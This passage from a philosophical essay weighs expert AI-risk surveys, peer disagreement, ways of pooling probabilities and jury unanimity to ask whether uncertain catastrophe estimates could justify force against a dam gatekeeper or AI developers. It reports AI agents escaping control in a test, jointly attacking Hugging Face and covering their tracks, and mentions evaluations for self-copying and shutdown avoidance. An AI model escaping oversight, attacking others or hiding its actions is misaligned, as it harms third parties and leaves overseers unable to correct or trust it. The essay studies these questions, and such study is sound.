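The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median moved by a fifth of its original value, and the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding can't be the main reason why they still disagreed, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

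The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI had abilities such as copying itself independently and avoiding being shut down. But the median pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of that gap.

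The groups disagreed partly about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%). They were also fairly close on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within 1,000 years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

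The two groups also had deeper disagreements that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' summary suggested that this trust might just reflect the position the worried group had to defend. Anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

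The project had 22 participants, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed, so the results can't show how opinion divides in general. The results also can't separate the effect of being a sceptic from that of being a superforecaster. They do show that intelligent people can study this question together for weeks, understand one another and still disagree widely.

### The public dispute of autumn 2026

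On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

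Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is good evidence of opinion inside the companies but only indirect evidence about AI. Hubinger's estimate is far above the panel's. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave more than twice that chance that it would kill everyone by about 2036.

However, the panel had answered before the summer's incidents. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes the most serious, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped its control during a test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face together and tried to cover their tracks. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The remaining steps may be much harder, so this does not imply a 50% chance of a takeover. But the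 incident was a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, which the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had said would move them more than theory.

Academic researchers in Spain were unconvinced by the warnings. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports that Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela told a September briefing there was no basis for claiming that the world is on the brink of an existential risk. He accepted, however, that AI had become capable enough to make cybersecurity and weak regulation urgent problems. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, saw the warnings as marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility.

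Marketing may explain some of what companies say, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he gave up his job to give it. A self-interested warning can also be true. Ball objects, more convincingly, that journalists treated the people who make AI as the people who know best what it will do to society. Someone who builds a system knows how it behaves in tests, but that doesn't make him an authority on how governments, armies or hospitals would respond to it.

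Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. Intelligence doesn't guarantee this, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled but showed little concern for anyone. He also argues that people could fight back with equally powerful AIs of their own, which is a stronger argument, though it assumes those AIs would stay loyal. Franzen is a journalist, as he acknowledges, so his scepticism doesn't add to the disagreement among experts.

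A more substantial challenge came in November from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who expect AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative but argue that people and organisations will adapt to it slowly, which will limit the speed of its effects. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They still take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they want society to become more resilient in case other protections fail. If they are right, sudden catastrophe is less likely but still possible, because slow adaptation by organisations would not hold back attackers or runaway software.

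METR's reviews of Anthropic concern a narrower question, the danger from models that already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden *misalignment*, meaning aims that conflict with what their makers intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

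A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These findings are compatible with Hubinger's estimate, because he was forecasting ten years of new systems. But if the models in use in July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a defender's use of force against their developers would have been preventive, with all the difficulties of acting against a threat that doesn't exist yet.

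### What the experts disagree about

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a catastrophe, since someone who doubts that humanity will go extinct may still fear a disaster that kills most people. The participants in the 2023 collaboration also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32%. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The gap between the groups was still large, but it fell from a factor of more than 160 to a factor of 32.

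The word "catastrophe" also covers different causes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes between people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Two experts could both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% but disagree about where the danger comes from, with one thinking of terrorists with an AI-designed virus and the other of a system that escapes its makers.

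Estimates of risk also depend on how fast people expect AI to progress. Suppose two people accept the panel's medians for 2100 and consider only the slow and rapid scenarios. One thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and arrives at an overall risk of 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). The other thinks it is 75% likely and arrives at 8%, twice as high, even though they agree about how dangerous each scenario would be. Experts do differ this much about speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an affordable AI system would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

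Other disagreements are about facts that nobody can check yet, such as whether an AI with dangerous goals would reveal them in testing. Better evidence could settle some of these, which is why the summer's incidents were important.

People's values also affect what they decide to do about the risk. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in a later round, the panel associated rapid progress with benefits such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Someone with a fatal illness and someone with young children might accept the same forecasts, including a 10% estimate of the risk, and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

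### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so expertise has to come from something related. Safety researchers know the arguments for worrying, engineers know the systems, and superforecasters have been right about other things. In Field's survey, the answer a defender gets depends largely on which group they consult. Almost no safety researchers think the risks are overstated, while most people in industry lean towards thinking so.

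Field also found that the least worried people knew least about safety research. 63% of his respondents had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to want the same things, such as survival. This is some reason to discount the least worried respondents' opinions, because people need to know an argument to have good grounds for rejecting it. But it is weak evidence that the argument is right. People who believe a false theory can also know its terms better than its critics do, and people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

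People who expected rapid AI progress have the better forecasting record on related questions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecasts for AI research tasks in 2025 were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of that group saw more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction from human-level AI. By contrast, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance in 2025 that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, though SMC Spain notes that mathematicians accused the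 company of plagiarism.

That record should make people take rapid progress more seriously, and so raise their estimate of the danger, but only somewhat. Both sides in the 2023 collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, and they disagreed about what it would do. Someone who predicts test scores very well can still be wrong about whether a high-scoring machine would kill anyone.

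There is also no established science to appeal to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the study of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to seize control. Much of the relevant evidence is also private. Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that the company withheld from the published report. People inside the companies therefore know things that outside academics don't, but they also stand to gain more from pressing ahead. Cotra proposes that investigators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Until they do, no group's opinion deserves the authority that engineers have about dams. It is also unclear how independent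 the opinions within each group are.

### From a threat to a person

The surveys are good evidence that a catastrophe is a serious possibility. The median expert puts the danger at 2% even if progress is slow, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss that, especially after AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked real companies. But surveys measure opinion. In Rodin's Russian roulette case, the odds can be checked by counting chambers, but nobody can check the panel's 10% that way, and averaging more opinions wouldn't change that.

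The panel's slow-progress figure is 2%, the same as Bruno's estimate for the slope, but his estimate covers only what will happen if one man carries out one order. The experts' figure covers everything anyone might do with AI before 2100, including systems that nobody has designed and crimes by people who haven't been born. Nobody asked the experts how much of the danger comes from a particular company or one of its employees.

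The closest figure in the surveys is the eight-percentage-point difference between slow and rapid progress by 2100. It doesn't measure the effect of deliberately slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be harder than expected, and that world would differ from ours in many other ways.

If the risk were exactly 10% and five companies contributed equally to it, which are very generous assumptions for the defender, each company would account for two percentage points. Stopping one might reduce the risk by much less, because the other four could take over its customers and staff. An engineer whose employer could replace him within a month would account for almost none of the risk. The survey figures are even less useful for judging his liability, which depends on what he has done and what he could have foreseen. Hubinger and a manager who ignores every warning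 could work for the same company and give the same estimate of the risk, even though Hubinger is trying to reduce it.

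## What disagreement among equals does to a permission to harm

Ana and Bruno based their estimates of 60% and 2% on the same measurements, so each estimate is evidence about whether the other engineer read the measurements correctly. Philosophers disagree about how much this evidence should change Ana's mind. Some also argue that disagreement can limit what a person may do.

Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally able to judge it. *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland 2017) distinguishes two more exact definitions. On the first, peers have the same evidence and background knowledge and are equally intelligent, unbiased and good at reasoning. On the second, which Cosker-Rowland prefers, they need only be equally likely to be right. A professional mathematician reasons better than most people but is no more likely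 to get 4 × 12 right, so on that question she is their peer only under the second definition.

Ana and Bruno are peers on either definition. AI experts rarely are, because their training and evidence differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) suggests that this matters less than it seems to. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if nobody can tell which is heavier, anyone planning around their weights should treat them alike. Similarly, disagreement between a safety researcher and a sceptical forecaster counts as long as nobody has a good reason to think one of them is better placed to judge.

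### Meeting halfway or standing firm

On the *conciliatory view*, disagreement with a peer requires you to move substantially towards the peer's opinion. In the standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that they each owe $43, while the other calculates $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. They shouldn't settle on the average, $44, which neither of them calculated.

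Adam Elga argues for the view by considering what would happen if people favoured themselves. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, retells the argument with two equally good copy-editors who count the mistakes in a long series of articles without an answer key. Suppose one of them gives her own count a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. By the end of the series she will be almost certain that she is the better editor, although she has learned only that her colleague often disagreed with her. Ana would make the same mistake if she favoured her own figure at dam after dam, and Bruno could conclude by the same method that he was the better engineer.

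The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that conciliation ignores what the original evidence supports. In his example, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They compromise on 80%, but it is hard to believe that compromise alone makes this figure reasonable. Christensen replies that each peer responded reasonably to the other's opinion but started from an unreasonable one. That seems right, but it means an opinion can be badly wrong even after everyone has conciliated.

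On the *steadfast view*, you may sometimes rationally keep your opinion despite a peer's disagreement. Kelly defended a version in 2005. Ana's and Bruno's judgements are equally good evidence about what the measurements show, but they point in opposite directions, so they cancel out and leave only the measurements. If the measurements supported 60% before Bruno spoke, they still support 60% afterwards.

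But an engineer who had misread the measurements would find this argument just as convincing. In the restaurant case, even the friend who added correctly seems to have reason to be less confident. In 2010, Kelly gave up the argument for a compromise on which both the original evidence and the peers' opinions count.

Other philosophers reach a steadfast conclusion through *permissivism*, which holds that the same evidence can allow more than one rational opinion. The teaching handout *Peer Disagreement* gives the example of two jurors, one 75% sure that the butler did it and the other 95% sure. It doesn't seem absurd to call both reasonable. If they are, Bruno's dissent doesn't have to mean that Ana made an error.

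But 60% is thirty times 2%, and believing that one set of measurements supports both is much harder. Permissivism would also show only that Ana was rational, which would be little comfort to the gatekeeper if the engineer who injured him was wrong. Justin points out that two people can both be rational when they can't both be accurate.

### Two ways to split the difference

If Ana and Bruno decide to compromise, they still have to choose how to combine their probabilities. The simplest method is to average them, which gives 31%. This is the right figure for someone who thinks each engineer's estimate is equally likely to be the sound one.

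Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. A 60% probability means odds of 1.5 to 1 (0.6/0.4), and 2% means odds of about 0.0204 to 1 (0.02/0.98). Their geometric mean is about 0.175, which converts back to a probability of about 15% (0.175/1.175). The expected death toll is 155 under the first method and about 75 under the second.

| Who is consulted | Average of the probabilities | Geometric average of the odds |
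|---|---|---|
| Ana (60%) and Bruno (2%) | 31% | 15% |
| Ana and someone who says 0.02% | 30% | 2% |
| Nine engineers who agree with Ana, and Bruno | 54% | 49% |
| Ana, and nine engineers who agree with Bruno | 8% | 3% |

As the second row shows, the ordinary average barely changes when the sceptic's estimate becomes a hundred times smaller, while the geometric average falls sharply. This matters for AI, where sceptics often give tiny figures. The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%, which pool to 10% with the ordinary method and 1.7% with the geometric one.

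Geometric averaging also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a new measurement is three times as likely if the slope will fail as if it will hold. Geometric averaging gives 34% whether the engineers pool their opinions before or after accounting for the measurement. Ordinary averaging gives 57% if they pool first and 44% if they pool afterwards. But if anyone puts the risk at exactly zero, the geometric average is also zero, however many people disagree.

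Whichever method they use, Ana would no longer think a collapse more likely than not, so her confidence would not meet the stricter standards of certainty. But a rule that only weighs chances against stakes would still permit the injury, even at Bruno's 2%. Under such a rule, conciliation alone doesn't protect the gatekeeper, so his protection has to come from some other effect of the disagreement.

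### The argument from caution

Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that people have a duty to avoid serious moral risks when they can. His argument is about eating meat, but it can be adapted to Ana:

1. Suppose you should either believe that an act is seriously wrong or suspend judgement about whether it is, and you know that not doing it isn't wrong. Then you should not do it.
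2. When the people best placed to judge are deeply divided over whether an act is seriously wrong, you should suspend judgement about it.
3. They are divided over whether injuring the gatekeeper would be seriously wrong, because they are divided over the slope.
4. Ana knows that leaving him alone is not wrong.
5. So she should not injure him.

A case that the handout credits to Matheson shows the appeal of the first premise. Vlad is about to crush a car at a junkyard. One friend screams that she has just seen her daughter climb into it, while another says he has been watching and saw nobody. Vlad shouldn't crush the car, even if it later turns out to be empty.

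The fourth premise is the weak point. Vlad loses very little by waiting, but if Ana leaves the gatekeeper alone, 500 people may drown. Matheson accepts that his principle doesn't settle what to do when refraining may also be seriously wrong. His example is cancer research on animals. Some people think it is gravely wrong to do this research, and others think it would be gravely wrong to abandon it. So if Ana's only options are to injure the gatekeeper or let the water rise, the principle doesn't forbid her to injure him.

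The principle does apply if Ana has a third option. Matheson requires only that she know of a permissible alternative. Warning the villagers and going to court are clearly permissible, so while those options are open, the principle forbids force, as the necessity requirement already does. The principle may also apply when force is permissible but optional. Many people who would allow Ana to cripple an innocent man to save the village wouldn't say that she had to. If they are right, she knows that refusing is permissible, and the disagreement about the slope then makes the injury wrong. This reasoning is less convincing if she would only bruise his arm, because many people would think she had a duty to do that to save 500 lives.

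Caution sometimes favours action. Matheson's *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (2021) extends the principle to charitable giving, where the safe course is to give. The principle also applies to the dam's managers, whose position is much like Vlad's. A qualified engineer has told them that people may die, and they could postpone the filling without wronging anyone. The filling therefore violates the principle more clearly than Ana's use of force does. Someone worried about AI could say the same about companies that keep developing it, although the companies would reply that delay also leads to deaths by postponing medical advances. But even if the managers are acting wrongly, it doesn't follow that Ana may injure their employee.

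Matheson also considers the charge that the principle makes people spineless. If a society's moral experts were evenly split over interracial marriage, the principle would forbid such marriages, since not marrying is morally safe. He largely accepts this and says that a bad intellectual climate can reduce what people may do. That is hard to believe about marriage, which wrongs nobody, but more plausible about an act that will certainly injure someone. He makes an exception for a person who has good reason to think that moral progress depends on her. For defensive harm, this exception needs to be applied strictly, because people drawn to political violence often believe that moral progress depends on them.

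### Whether doubt about a moral belief changes what one may do

Cosker-Rowland discusses a simpler principle, that an act is permissible only if you are justified in believing that it is. Suppose Penny, a police officer at a shooting range, has no good grounds for ruling out that a cleaner is moving around behind the targets. It seems impermissible for her to shoot. If the principle is correct and disagreement removes people's justification for many of their moral beliefs, many disputed acts are wrong, and conciliation has large practical consequences.

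The example is less decisive than it looks, because a fact-relative theorist can say that Penny would be reckless to shoot but would do nothing wrong if there was no cleaner. The principle also lacks Matheson's condition about the alternative, which makes it too strict for Ana. If qualified people disagree about both whether she may injure the gatekeeper and whether she may stand by, she isn't justified in believing that either is permissible, so the principle forbids both. Penny doesn't have this problem because nothing bad happens if she doesn't shoot.

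Cosker-Rowland also suggests that if people who ignore their peers' moral opinions do more harm than good, schools have a reason to teach pupils to take disagreement seriously. As an example of the danger, Cosker-Rowland quotes a neo-Nazi who said the greatest gift she inherited from her father was not caring what anybody else thought. But an early campaigner against slavery might have valued the same trait, so this one case can't show that ignoring others' opinions does more harm than good overall.

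### One juror against eleven

The legal scholar Youngjae Lee uses the conciliatory view to explain why a criminal conviction should require a unanimous jury. The argument in *Reasonable Doubt and Disagreement* (2018), which Barbara Levenbook reviewed for Jotwell, runs roughly as follows:

1. A jury may convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose this means a probability of at least 85%.
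2. Jurors who have heard the same evidence are peers about the facts.
3. Peers should give one another's opinions equal weight.
4. If eleven jurors are 90% sure that the defendant is guilty and the twelfth is only 20% sure, the average is about 84% ((11 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 12). So all twelve should vote to acquit.
5. Real jurors often fail to adjust their opinions, or refuse to regard the dissenter as a peer.
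6. A unanimity rule prevents them from convicting when, if they had adjusted, they would have acquitted.
7. So the standard of proof supports a unanimity rule.

The argument seems to apply even more strongly to Ana. Even after hearing both sides at trial, a court can't imprison someone if one of the twelve jurors firmly dissents. Ana has held no trial, and one of the two engineers dissents.

However, the fourth step depends on the pooling rule and the threshold. Averaging the odds geometrically gives 87% for the same jury, which is enough to convict. If guilt had to be at least 90% likely, a single doubter would prevent conviction no matter how many other jurors were exactly 90% sure. With a threshold of 80%, the dissenter in Lee's example would make no difference.

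Littlejohn's *Eleven Angry Men* offers a more basic objection. Suppose a juror needs to be 90% sure to believe that a defendant is guilty. In one jury, all twelve members are 90% sure. In another, eleven are 95% sure and one is 80% sure, for an average of about 94%. The second jury has less doubt overall, but under a unanimity rule only the first can convict. Littlejohn concludes that if unanimity is a good rule, the reasons for it must come from outside the theory of knowledge. *Informative Jury Disagreement* (2026) adds that a dissenting vote is a sign that jurors haven't simply followed one another, which makes the votes to convict better evidence.

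These objections show that a defender doesn't need unanimous support. The permission to harm depends on how much doubt qualified people have collectively. This doesn't help Ana much, because Bruno's doubt is half of the expert opinion she has.

The comparison with juries fails for a different reason. In many American states, a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, so a divided jury reaches no verdict (Povilonis 2026). Ana has no equivalent of a hung jury, because the water keeps rising while she hesitates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people can suspend judgement about a claim but not about an action, since failing to decide whether to do something amounts to not doing it. Lee's argument may establish what she should believe about the slope, but it doesn't show that preventing a flood requires as much agreement as punishing a criminal.

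### What the gatekeeper could accept

The arguments from caution and from juries both assume that Bruno's dissent should change what Ana believes. If the steadfast view is right and she may keep her 60%, neither gives her much reason to hold back. A third argument avoids this problem by starting from the gatekeeper:

1. It is permissible to injure someone seriously only if the injury can be justified to him.
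2. A justification to him must rest on grounds that he could accept if he were reasonable and well informed.
3. Ana's justification rests on the claim that the slope will probably fail.
4. The gatekeeper could be reasonable and well informed and still reject that claim, because Bruno is and does.
5. So Ana can't justify the injury to him, and it is not permissible.

The first two premises resemble the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They don't require the gatekeeper to agree, because then every attacker could protect himself by objecting. A man who runs at you with a knife can't reasonably deny that he is attacking you. Neither can the enemy in the Paralysis Case, because he wrote the plan in his diary, even though the police don't believe you. The argument therefore permits defence against a threat that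 the attacker can't reasonably deny, and raises difficulties only when people can honestly dispute the threat.

Permissivism makes the argument stronger. If the measurements allow both 60% and 2%, Ana can rationally keep her figure, but she has to admit that the gatekeeper can rationally rely on Bruno's. She would then be injuring the gatekeeper based on an opinion that, by her own account, he has no duty to share.

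But the villagers can make the same demand. The managers are exposing them to a flood because they trust Bruno's estimate, and the villagers could reasonably reject that estimate because Ana rejects it. The managers can't reply that they would only be allowing harm while Ana would be doing it, since closing the gates is also an action. If each side can reasonably reject the other's grounds, the argument can't favour the gatekeeper alone.

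The argument does show the value of a procedure that both sides could accept before knowing the result, such as a court hearing or a jointly chosen panel of engineers. If Ana ignores such a procedure, the gatekeeper has a complaint against her whether or not the slope fails. If the managers refuse to take part, they lose much of their right to complain, although the gatekeeper may have had no say in their decision.

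The argument also doesn't rule out everything Ana might do. The gatekeeper can't reasonably reject the 2% figure, which even Bruno endorses. That figure might justify standing in the gatekeeper's way for an hour while somebody calls the regulator. To justify breaking his arm, Ana would have to rely on a higher figure, which he can reasonably dispute.

### Whether any dissenter has a veto

Cosker-Rowland applies the conciliatory view only when opinion among peers is substantially divided, roughly between 40/60 and 60/40, so a single crank's disagreement would not remove a permission to use force to save the village. In Matheson's example, nine diners calculate that they each owe $37 and a tenth gets $39. The best explanation is that the tenth made a mistake. Likewise, if nine engineers agreed with Ana and only Bruno disagreed, the pooled estimate would still be about 50%.

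Tebben (2013), in *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution*, goes further and thinks that people should usually hold firm against one peer on one occasion, but not against many. A great baseball player can miss a curve ball, but if he misses twenty in a row, it is no longer believable that he can hit them. On Tebben's view, Ana can likewise suppose that Bruno has slipped up once, so she might keep her 60% against him alone. But she can't keep supposing this about every competent engineer who disagrees with her, so she shouldn't keep her 60% if many do.

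This reply protects defenders from isolated dissenters. It doesn't help someone who wants to use force over AI, because sceptics about an AI catastrophe are far too numerous to count as isolated. Giving each expert a formal veto would be a bad idea anyway, because experts might vote strategically. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) describes research suggesting that unanimity rules can encourage jurors to do so.

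Dissenters may also be biased or paid. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists experts' interests among the evidence a layperson can use to decide which experts to trust, along with their arguments, credentials, track records and how many other experts agree with them. If the dam company is paying Bruno a bonus for finishing on time, Ana has a good reason to give his opinion less weight. But the reason must be independent of the dispute. She can't dismiss him on the grounds that the slope is obviously unstable, since that is what he denies.

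Exposing an expert as bribed also helps the defender less than she may expect. If Ana ignores Bruno completely, she returns to 60% and has no new evidence about the slope. She should also check herself for bias. Cosker-Rowland discusses Ben Sherman's proposal that people may refuse to treat dissenters as peers if the dissenters' beliefs are dogmatic or biased and their own are not. Cosker-Rowland objects that people on the right side of a question are often dogmatic too. Ana has staked her reputation on her warning, which could bias her as much as a bonus would bias Bruno. In the dispute over AI, some of the gravest warnings come from people paid by AI companies, and many sceptics work elsewhere, so financial interest doesn't clearly discredit either side.

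Another objection is that the conciliatory view undermines itself. Philosophers who are peers disagree about the view, so its supporters should apparently lose confidence in it. Ana might conclude that she can ignore Bruno until philosophers resolve their disagreement. Matheson replies that a view can be true even if nobody is justified in believing it. He adds that doubts about the view don't restore Ana's confidence. If she can't tell how much Bruno's opinion should count, she can't tell how well her evidence supports 60%.

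That reply depends on the assumption that doubts about your evidence should make you doubt your conclusion, which some steadfast philosophers deny. Justin considers this an open question but thinks that if the assumption is true, the conciliatory view probably follows. Ana can't treat either view as established. An unsettled debate in epistemology is a poor reason to risk another person's safety, especially since the steadfast view is only that she may sometimes keep her opinion, not that she may always act on it.

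### Dissent about the threat and dissent about force

Suppose a third engineer, Chiara, accepts Ana's 60% but thinks it would be wrong to injure the gatekeeper, because he is only following orders he has good reason to trust. Averaging probabilities can't account for her objection, since she agrees with Ana about the number. A new borehole might change Bruno's mind but not hers.

Lee thinks jurors should give one another's views equal weight about what happened, but not about moral questions such as whether the defendant was reckless. Jurors often disagree about such questions, so if they averaged their moral opinions, many controversial cases would end in acquittal. The jury would also no longer do its job of expressing the community's conscience. Levenbook finds Lee's explanation unconvincing but defends the same conclusion on the ground that twelve jurors will rarely be equally good at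 moral reasoning.

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, denies that the conciliatory view leads to general doubt about morality. As Cosker-Rowland explains her position, disagreement about the facts can require you to reconsider, but you have no positive reason to regard someone who rejects your fundamental moral principles as a peer. Cosker-Rowland replies that people who disagree about one moral question, such as the treatment of animals, often agree about nearly everything else and respect each other's judgement, which gives them good reason to treat each other as peers on the disputed question too. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues for the stronger conclusion that people have to suspend judgement when basic moral intuitions conflict, because they trust their own intuitions without any positive evidence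 that these are reliable and so have to trust other people's in the same way.

Chiara is the kind of dissenter Cosker-Rowland has in mind. She and Ana agree about murder, about rescuing people and about the danger to the village, so Ana can't dismiss her as someone with no moral sense. Chiara's objection also fits Matheson's principle better than Bruno's does, because Matheson wrote it for people who may know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what is right. But here too, if it might be seriously wrong to let the villagers drown, applying the principle to Chiara's dissent doesn't settle what Ana should do.

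The two questions also call for different expertise. Ana's and Bruno's training makes them authorities on slopes but not on when people may injure one another. If a hundred engineers endorsed Ana's 60%, the danger would be more credible, but they might all still agree with Chiara that Ana may not injure the gatekeeper.

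## Risk estimates formed inside closed communities

Suppose a hundred engineers endorse Ana's 60% estimate, but they all trained at her institute, use the same model of wet clay and talk mostly to one another. How much their agreement should add to her confidence depends on why they agree and how they would treat a report like Bruno's, even though their number makes the danger look well established.

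### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two ways a community can lose touch with outside opinion. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear some relevant voices because their sources leave them out, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics may hear about every new opera and miss his country's slide into fascism. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber more fully as a community that trusts its members far more than anyone else, because it discredits outsiders and inflates insiders' credentials. His definition also requires members to accept core beliefs, which include the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

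If Ana's colleagues have never seen Bruno's report, somebody can give it to them, but if they believe dam companies pay every engineer who calls a slope safe, reading it may make them surer than before.

Nguyen describes a real case of this kind. Members of an online forum came to believe that a pizza restaurant was the centre of a child trafficking ring. A would-be defender among them, Edgar Welch, went there armed to investigate, concluded that there were no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other members decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

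Calling a group an "echo chamber" can become a way of dismissing its members. In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham argue that the usual definitions, including Nguyen's, fit almost every group that people learn from, because nobody has time to consider every source fully. Engineers who ignore a fortune-teller's opinion of the slope are also discrediting an outsider in advance. Nguyen accepts that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have been wise to distrust most people. So a critic who calls a group an echo chamber still has to show that its members' distrust is undeserved.

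### Warnings about what outsiders will say

The philosopher Endre Begby uses the term *evidential pre-emption* for when a speaker weakens contrary evidence before the audience encounters it, typically by saying "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) sets out Begby's two arguments that such a warning can make it rational to discount the evidence when it arrives.

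If Ana's old professor tells her that a slope will fail and that Bruno will say otherwise, she might discount Bruno's disagreement for two reasons. First, trusting someone's claim involves trusting their judgement of all the evidence for and against it, so Ana seems to have the professor's assurance that Bruno's reasons are no good. Second, people should generally change their minds less over evidence they expected than over evidence that surprises them, and the professor has told Ana what to expect.

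Butzer replies that the warning alone gives you no reason to dismiss people who disagree. If a stranger tells you that it is 2 p.m. and adds that other people may say 4 p.m., you should trust her less. Begby would say that this case lacks a plausible explanation of why the others would be wrong, which political disputes usually supply. But a passer-by's opinion of a controversial court ruling does not become more credible when she warns you that others will disagree. If a professor of constitutional law gives the same warning, you may be entitled to ignore patrons of your local bar who disagree with her, but only because you already had reason to think that she knew more than they did. Her warning gives you no reason to ignore an equally eminent professor who disagrees.

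A calculation supports Butzer. Suppose Bruno calls a sound slope safe 90% of the time and a doomed one safe 30% of the time. Ana starts with a 60% probability that the slope is doomed, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Bruno is a third as likely to call a doomed slope safe as a sound one, so his verdict of "safe" should lower her odds to 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%. A reliable warning that this verdict is coming would only give her the same evidence earlier. The professor can keep her at 60% only by convincing her that Bruno would call any slope safe, since his verdict would then be equally likely whether the slope is sound or doomed. Ana can test that claim about Bruno by looking for slopes he has condemned.

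Nguyen adds that followers may trust a leader more after he correctly predicts that outsiders will disagree with him. But anyone with an unusual opinion can predict disagreement, whether the opinion is true or false, so the leader deserves no credit for predicting it.

### How much agreement adds

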